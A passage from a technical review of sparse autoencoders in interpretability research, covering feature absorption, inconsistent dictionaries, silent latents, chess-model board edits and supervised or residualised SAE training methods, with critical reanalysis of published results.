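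The researchers also measured how often absorption occurs. They counted the words that a probe classified correctly but on which the letter's own latents were inactive and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller set for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. They conclude that changing an SAE's width or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem.

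Chess has many implications of this sort. Any latent for a configuration that includes a knight on f3 could absorb the knight, and the general knight latent would then not activate in those positions. Davis and colleagues used a wide dictionary and a very low L0, so absorption seems likely in their SAEs, but nobody has measured it in them.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Whether a test fails may also depend on which dictionary the training happened to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. The problem appeared in three language models and with several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more consistent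 than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, combined SAEs of different sizes and concluded that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one and found that many of these directions were combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, so many of the large SAE's latents could be broken down further. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from related work in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

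The chess model's board has the same ambiguity. The probe direction for "white knight" was close to the sum of the directions for "white" and "knight", so the board can be described either as 768 facts about pieces on squares or as 512 facts that give colour and type separately (eight for each square). The first description needs 32 active latents at the start of a game and the second needs 64, so a sparsity penalty favours the first. An SAE that learned the second would not be wrong, but it would score badly on a test for one latent per piece and square.

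Davis and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer, so their results don't show how much the edits vary between training runs. Repeating the test with SAEs from several runs would show this and also help identify the cause of the failure. A decoded difference of means depends only on the SAE's reconstructions, so two SAEs with similar reconstructions should give similar difference-of-means edits, even if most of their latents differ. If the decoded probe edits varied much more between runs than the difference-of-means edits did, the choice of latents would be a likely cause.

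### Latents that match a direction but never fire

Researchers sometimes check a dictionary by comparing its decoder directions with known directions in the model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a latent can fail under intervention even when its direction matches a known one nearly perfectly. Most of the audit uses a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers. The network drops the ten least important features and stores the other 22 in overlapping directions, so the right answers are known exactly.

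Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on these activations and paired each stored feature with the latent with the closest decoder direction. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, and an exactly opposite direction also counted as a match. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only one feature and set its matched latent to zero.

With four active latents, the SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. An SAE with 13 active latents recovered 18 features, and three of its matched latents never fired. All five latents had cosine similarities with their matched features of at least 0.986 in absolute value, and some were above 0.999. But setting these latents to zero when their feature is present has no effect, because they are already zero.

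In each case the network had stored two features in opposite directions. One latent matched both directions because the comparison ignored the sign. But an SAE's activations can't be negative, so the latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Bal could still steer the other feature by forcing the latent's activation below zero. In the two cases from the better SAE, this raised that feature's output 203 and 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

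These failures probably reflect a flaw in the matching rule more than one in the dictionary. To reconstruct the silent feature without negative activations, the SAE must have other latents that point at least partly in that feature's direction. A matching rule that took sign into account might have found one that fires. Researchers can easily catch the problem by checking whether a matched latent fires on examples of its feature. The same problem could arise in chess if the model stored white and black pieces on a square as opposite directions.

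The abstract gives a much more alarming figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in the worse SAE had latents that never fired. This figure comes from an earlier training run, in which 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, but most of those matches were below the 0.90 threshold, so they didn't count as recovered. SAEs with that setting had recovered only 11% of the features on average. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new training run, but a rise from 11% to 82% (18 of 22) is hard to explain that way.

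Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, using a difference of means to estimate each concept's unknown true direction. Even at a lower threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of those seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean that the dictionary lacks separate latents for them, or that the estimated directions had something else in common, such as the way Bal wrote the prompts.

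### Using an SAE to choose layers

An SAE might help an experimenter decide where to edit even if it can't supply the edit. Lei and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B. Their edit was the change in the model's weights from training on number theory problems. To choose layers, they divided each latent's average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects, then scored each layer by the highest ratio among its latents. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4.

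| Change added to the original model | Number theory accuracy | Subjects with a significant gain, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| Full weight change, all layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| Weight change projected onto SAE directions, selected layers | 33.9% | 0 |
| Full weight change, 14 selected layers | 39.4% | 5 |

The projection kept about 2.1% of the weight change's size with 16,000 latents per layer and 3.5% with 262,000. Lei and colleagues conclude that SAEs are useful for choosing layers but not for filtering what to add to them.

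However, the small percentages are weak evidence about the SAE's directions. Lei and colleagues' projection formula uses only dᵀΔWd for each decoder direction d, where ΔW is the weight change. This measures how much the change maps each direction onto itself and ignores any change that makes one feature activate another. Keeping only the diagonal of a random 2,500 × 2,500 matrix would likewise leave about 2% of its size. Most of the loss may therefore come from the projection formula, whatever directions it uses.

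The evidence for choosing layers this way is encouraging but incomplete. Raising the cut-off to 4.5 left only the 11 highest-scoring layers, which were not sufficient: nearly all the gain disappeared, although a different set of 11 layers kept most of it. The evidence also lacks a comparison with random sets of 14 layers. A hand-picked block of middle layers gave significant gains in three subjects, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer layers.

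These results also concern weights, while a decoded edit changes activations directly. In the chess model, the best layer for reading the latents was a poor one for editing, so experimenters who use an SAE to choose a layer should test the choice with an edit they know works.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts for six tests. A random dictionary, like the control Makelov and colleagues used, has fixed random decoder directions. An ideal dictionary has one direction for each fact, estimated from labelled examples, and its latents follow the true board.

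| Test | Lost information | Mismatched latents | Faulty edit | Nonlinear state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reconstruction | Much worse than on the activation | About as good as on the activation | About as good as on the activation | Possibly poor on both |
| Raw and decoded differences of means | Only the raw one works | Both work, but decoded probe weights fail | Both fail at the original settings | Both fail at all settings |
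| Sweep of strengths and layers for the decoded edit | Fails everywhere | Fails or disturbs other facts everywhere | Works at some settings | Fails everywhere, as do raw edits |
| Denser SAE | Readout and edit both improve | Edit improves only if the latents match better | Little change | Little change |
| Random dictionary with an equally good readout | Uninformative | Edits about as well as the trained SAE | Uninformative | Uninformative |
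| Ideal dictionary, edited in the same way | Works | Works | Fails until the settings are right | Fails at all settings |

The causes can occur together, but the predictions assume that only one is present, so the order of the tests matters. It makes sense to begin with a raw edit and sweep its strength and layer, because no other result is interpretable until some edit works. The probe on the reconstruction comes next, since it needs no edit. Training a new SAE is worthwhile only after these two tests.

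A difference of means can also fail because it includes correlated facts, so a failure of both versions doesn't prove that the state is nonlinear. Matched pairs of positions or the joint pattern would reduce this problem.

The random dictionary is useful mainly when an edit succeeds. If random directions do as well as learned ones, the success isn't evidence that the SAE found the model's variables. Such controls may be needed more in some domains than in others. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights learned features much like those from trained models. By contrast, an SAE trained on a chess model with random weights recovered almost none of the board.

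### What probably went wrong in chess

The easiest explanation to reject for the chess model is that it represents the state nonlinearly. Ordinary probe edits work, which shows that the residual stream contains directions that change pieces reasonably well, even if those directions aren't perfectly independent.

Davis and colleagues say the likely cause is the SAE's poor choice of units, "not primarily information loss from sparsity". Their readout scores suggest the opposite. The table shows each probe's gain in accuracy over the embedding baseline of 0.78.

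| Layer | Gain of the ordinary probe | Gain of the SAE-latent probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 67% |

The SAE-latent probe kept almost none of the gain at the layers where edits work best. As explained earlier, mismatched latents alone shouldn't cause this, so the remaining explanations are lost information or badly fitted latent probes.

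The latent probes may have been poorly fitted. Davis and colleagues trained each ordinary probe on about 120,000 positions in batches of 2,000, for 15 or 20 epochs (the article gives both numbers), which makes 900 to 1,200 updates. If they used the same settings for the latent probes, that may have been too few updates for latents that rarely fire. But a latent probe of the same size reached 0.88 at layer 10, so the training can't have failed in general. The researchers also report that their SAEs had substantial unused capacity in the early layers. If so, the low number of active latents was probably a tighter limit there than dictionary size.

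Mismatched latents also can't explain why the decoded difference of means failed. Lost information would explain both failed edits and the low readout scores, which makes it a simpler explanation than the main alternative, which needs two separate faults. In that alternative, badly fitted probes caused the low scores, and either a poor choice of strength or interference from the stage of the game caused the difference of means to fail. This is still plausible because the article reports no sweep of strengths or layers for the SAE edits.

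Lost information and fragmentation may also partly overlap as explanations. With so few active latents, the chess SAEs probably had to combine some pieces and leave others out, so a denser SAE could reduce both problems. Davis and colleagues write in their conclusion that the SAEs failed to reconstruct board positions reliably, which sounds more like lost information than a poor choice of units.

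None of this makes the SAEs better for editing, and ordinary probes are still the practical choice in this model. But the failure is weak evidence against sparse dictionaries in general, partly because an SAE had relatively little to offer in this test. The chess model has 768 dimensions, which is also the number of possible facts about which piece is on which square. In principle, it could give each of these facts its own direction at right angles to the rest, though it has other things to store too. The less these directions overlap, the less an SAE can improve on an ordinary probe by separating them.

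The chess SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues would be a fairer test of fragmentation, because their latents are mismatched but seem to retain much more information about the board. An experimenter could run the decoded probe edit on them and compare it with raw and decoded differences of means. If both differences of means worked at some strength and the decoded probe failed at every strength, that would rule out lost information as a plausible explanation and give Davis and colleagues' account the support it now lacks.

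## Training dictionaries that support edits

A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few latents, which it can do without giving each fact its own latent. Some researchers have therefore used labels to tie latents to chosen concepts. Others use no labels but change the vector that the SAE reconstructs, or how heavily the loss weights errors in each direction.

### Fixing each concept's latents in advance

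The most direct way to use labels is to decide beforehand which latents belong to which concept. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that makes images from written prompts. They created about 1,500 prompts that combined concepts such as blond hair, being on horseback and holding a gun. In the SAE's code, each concept has a block of ten entries. If a prompt lacks the concept, its block is zero. If the prompt includes it, the block holds ten learned numbers that are the same in every prompt. Training adjusts these numbers and the decoder W to minimise

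‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

The columns of X are the prompt embeddings (the vectors that guide the image generator), the columns of Y are the codes, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the labels already determine which entries are zero. This SAE has no encoder either, so it can write concepts but can't read them from a new prompt.

To edit an image, the researchers set one concept's block to zero or fill in another's, then decode the result. They tested combinations that were missing from the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. They inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. They also chained edits, such as removing a gun, adding a coffee and then replacing the coffee with a cola. Some edits altered other parts of the image, and the researchers didn't measure how often.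 They concede that hair colour may be an easy case.

Each concept's block of ten numbers can express no more than a single latent could. The numbers never vary, so the decoder always turns them into the same vector, and the reconstruction is the sum of these vectors over the concepts in the prompt. Training therefore amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on the labels, which gives the joint pattern described earlier. Without an encoder, larger blocks would not change this, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that they would separate concepts more finely.

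### Adding labelled latents to an ordinary SAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder and labelled only a few latents. They trained GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Their SAE has 10,000 ordinary latents and six labelled ones, called slots, one for each kind of fact. The university slot should be active when a question asks where someone studied, whichever university it was.

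They trained the SAE for 100 epochs on reconstruction alone, then for 500 epochs with all of these terms:

| Loss term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | Squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | Activation of the ordinary latents |
| Alignment | 1 | Activation of the wrong slot instead of the right one |
| Orthogonality | 0.01 | Covariance between slots and ordinary latents |
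| Value | 0.5 | Errors in predicting the answer's first token from the right slot |

(The published loss totals add up only with another term, a penalty of weight 0.01 on covariance among the ordinary latents, although Yang and colleagues say they didn't train on it.)

The edit adds α times a slot's decoder direction to the residual stream. For a question about a person's birth date, an edit with the university slot should make the model name that person's university instead. At layer 6, this worked 54% of the time with α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the highest figure in the paper's tables is 84.7%. At α = 2, three-quarters of the failed edits still produced the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university.

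Yang and colleagues also left out one loss term at a time. The table shows how often the right slot was the most active on questions with new wording (chance is 16.7%) and how often edits worked at the best strength.

| Training | Right slot most active | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No orthogonality | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No value | 17.2% | 72.0% |

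Without the orthogonality term, readout from the slots is still fairly good, but edits through them do almost nothing. This is probably because the alignment loss trains only the encoder. A slot's decoder direction is trained only by the reconstruction loss, and if the ordinary latents already supply the same information, reconstruction doesn't require the slot. The orthogonality penalty discourages this duplication. Without the value term, readout is at chance, yet 72% of edits worked at a strength of 100, so choosing between these two SAEs by readout would select the worse one for editing.

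When slots and ordinary latents are uncorrelated, the decoder directions that minimise squared error are the coefficients from regressing the activations on the slots. So AlignSAE should also learn something close to the joint pattern. For two kinds of question, that pattern is roughly the difference between their average activations. Yang and colleagues compared their edits with a standard SAE and a linear probe, but not with this difference of means, which would be the most informative baseline.

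Their harder task uses questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 relations and 60 entities. The correct slot was always the most active at each step, but edits succeeded at most 7.86% of the time. Edits with the standard SAE succeeded 1.5% to 2.7% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among 60 entities. A linear probe also identified the relation almost perfectly, but its edits succeeded less often than AlignSAE's. Yang and colleagues suggest that an edit at one position and one layer can't redirect a computation that draws on many earlier positions. If so, better latents alone wouldn't make these edits reliable.

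### What labels give up

Researchers took up SAEs partly to find concepts that nobody had thought to label. The dictionary of El Harzli and colleagues cannot be used for this, since it contains only the concepts on their list. AlignSAE's ordinary latents can still reveal new concepts, but they may be as mixed or fragmented as in any other SAE. Labeling more concepts also takes more work. In a test with 91 relations from a database of facts, AlignSAE's most active slot was the right one for 98.7% of the training examples but only 75.7% of new ones. Yang and colleagues report no edits with that many relations.

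Labels can also remove an SAE's main advantage for editing, which is that it may separate a fact from an unlabelled confound. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that c holds in 70% of the cases with s and 30% of those without, and that only s has a slot. An ordinary latent for c would be correlated with the slot, so the orthogonality penalty discourages it. The SAE can avoid the penalty by including the predictable part of c in the slot's decoder direction. An edit would then add 0.4 of c for each unit of s, just as a difference of means does. The biographies don't test for this because the kind of question is unrelated to the person. It could be a serious problem in chess, where the pieces on the board are correlated with the stage of the game.

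A slot may even learn the confound instead of the concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that probes on a chess model with random weights scored 0.89 for castling rights, because these rights correlate with the move number and the form of the game transcript. Training the same slots on a model with random weights would reveal such shortcuts.

### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

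An SAE's target can also be changed without labels. Much of the residual stream passes from layer to layer with little change, so SAEs at different layers learn some of the same information repeatedly. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit a matrix A and a constant c that predict the activation h₂ at a later layer from the activation h₁ at an earlier one. They then train the later layer's SAE on the remainder:

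r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

A residualised SAE rebuilds h₂ by adding its output to the prediction from the earlier layer's reconstruction. The experiments used SAEs with 65,536 latents, k of them active per token, at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of the language model Pythia-1.4B.

The residualised SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for standard ones. But when the researchers replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions of the model's normal activations, the residualised SAEs preserved its predictions better at every k. In a more realistic setting, where each replacement also affected the input to later SAEs, they did better only at k = 160 and 320. In Gemma 2 9B, tested only at k = 160, they did roughly half as much damage to the model's predictions as standard SAEs in this second setting.

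### Better readout without better removal

Poduval and colleagues also used three tests from SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier uses only a few latents to predict a label, such as a person's profession from a short biography. The other two tests measure how setting chosen latents to zero affects a classifier.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each class, such as each profession. The experimenter removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.

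Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is stricter because the edit has to remove one attribute and preserve another that the probe has learned with it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of training a probe only on male professors and female nurses, so that it partly learns gender. The experimenter removes the latents most closely tied to gender, then tests the same probe on balanced data. The score is

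SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the removal, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. A score of 1 means the edit recovers all the accuracy lost to the bias, and a negative score means it lowers the probe's accuracy. The edit retains the reconstruction error, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains.

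In sparse probing with five latents at k = 40, the residualised SAEs scored 0.879 and the standard ones 0.849. The gap nearly disappeared by k = 320. The residualised SAEs also did better on TPP up to k = 160 when the researchers removed latents at every layer. But their average SCR scores were lower in every comparison:

| SAE and number of latents removed | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 160 | k = 320 |
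|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, n in total | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Residualised, n in total | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Standard, n per layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| Residualised, n per layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Neither type of SAE was good at this, since even the best average recovered only 4.5% of the lost accuracy. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing residualised latents at several layers at once also removes useful information, possibly because an early latent contributes to the reconstruction of every later layer through the fitted maps. Less duplication helps a probe that can use only five latents, but it may also make each removal affect more of the model.

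The SCR results also need caution because the test itself may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the SAEBench tests on one Gemma 2 2B SAE with different random seeds. To be reliable, a difference between two single runs had to exceed 0.012 for sparse probing with five latents, but 0.031 to 0.086 for SCR, depending on how many latents the test removed. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. These thresholds may not carry over exactly to Pythia, and averaging reduces noise, but the gain in readout is better supported than the gain in TPP or the loss in SCR.

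Training an SAE to preserve the model's output doesn't guarantee better edits. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained this way had similar prediction losses to other SAEs but notably lower scores on RAVEL, TPP and SCR.

Residualising would also change where to find the latent for a chess piece. If the model has encoded a bishop's square by layer 3 and the fitted map A predicts that information at layer 7, the layer 7 SAE doesn't need a latent for it. An experimenter would have to edit the layer 3 latent and use A to calculate the corresponding change at layer 7.

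### Removing the output layer's scaling

Squared error on an activation treats errors in every direction equally, but the model's output layer doesn't. This layer turns the final activation into logits and stretches some directions far more than others. Its matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ multiplies each coordinate by a gain σ_j, and U and V preserve lengths in the directions that the layer uses. If the SAE's errors in these coordinates before scaling are e_j, the squared error in the logits is

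Σ_j σ_j² e_j²

If the gains in two directions are 100 and 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared-error loss on the logits as an equal error in the second. Training an SAE on logits therefore strongly favors reproducing the first direction and neglecting the second. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) removes the gains by training on UVᵀ(h − μ), where h is the final activation and μ is its mean. This loses no information about the relative logits, because multiplying by the gains again restores them.

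Whether removing the gains helps depends on which coordinates the true features lie in. Xiao and Wilson created artificial data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with the largest gain 100 times the smallest. When they combined the features before applying the gains, removing the gains raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. In a separate experiment, they built the features directly in the output coordinates, and removing the gains lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. The spread of the gains therefore doesn't determine whether removing them helps.

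Correcting the loss alone isn't enough, because the encoder still receives scaled inputs. In another experiment with features combined before scaling, ordinary training on scaled data gave a similarity of 0.484. Correcting only the loss raised it to 0.628, and also removing the gains from the inputs raised it to 0.818.

On three small language models, removing the gains improved reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18 settings tested, but SAEs trained on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17 of them. Ordinary SAEs trained on the final activations did almost as well as those trained without gains, with explained variance at most 0.0124 lower. This is expected because, for these models, the two sets of inputs differ only by a rotation or reflection. The method therefore mainly corrects SAEs trained on logits, not ordinary ones.

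Better reconstruction also didn't give better detectors. When Xiao and Wilson chose one latent to detect a label such as an emotion or a news topic, a single raw coordinate chosen the same way did better in all 18 settings. In steering, learned directions beat the controls in one test on emotion labels, but not in two tests on the sentiment of generated text.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes a related method that rescales activations by their own variances and correlations instead of the output layer's gains. Xiao and Wilson found that whitening identified the active features in artificial data better than their own method in 34 of 36 comparisons. Whitening could also be applied at any layer, whereas their method concerns the last one. The chess edits worked best well before the last layer, and no single set of gains describes the effect of the layers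 in between, because they are nonlinear.

### Comparison with a linear probe

Anyone with enough labels to train a supervised dictionary can more easily train a linear probe. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) notes that edits with a probe can also be made without extra computation when the model runs, because adding the probe's direction to the bias of a layer's MLP has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream.

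A supervised dictionary may make better edits than a probe because its decoder learns something close to the activation pattern instead of the readout weights, but regressing the activations on the labels gives this pattern without an SAE. El Harzli and colleagues didn't compare their edits with a probe's, and AlignSAE's published advantage over a probe comes from the two-step questions, where over 90% of AlignSAE's edits failed. For concepts known in advance, it therefore makes sense to start with a probe and a regression.

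None of these studies applies the decoded-edit test to a known state such as a chess board. AlignSAE comes closest because each edit has a known correct answer, and adding a slot's decoder direction is the same as decoding a probe that gives all its weight to one latent. But the edit changes which fact the model looks up, not the fact itself. Poduval and colleagues measured effects on prediction loss and on separate classifiers, neither of which shows whether one represented fact changed while the others stayed fixed.

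A labelled chess dictionary that passed the test would show that the board can be edited through sparse latents, which is already likely because ordinary probe edits work. It wouldn't show that an SAE can find the right units by itself, since the labels would have supplied them. A residualised or whitened SAE that passed would be better evidence of that, because it is trained without labels.
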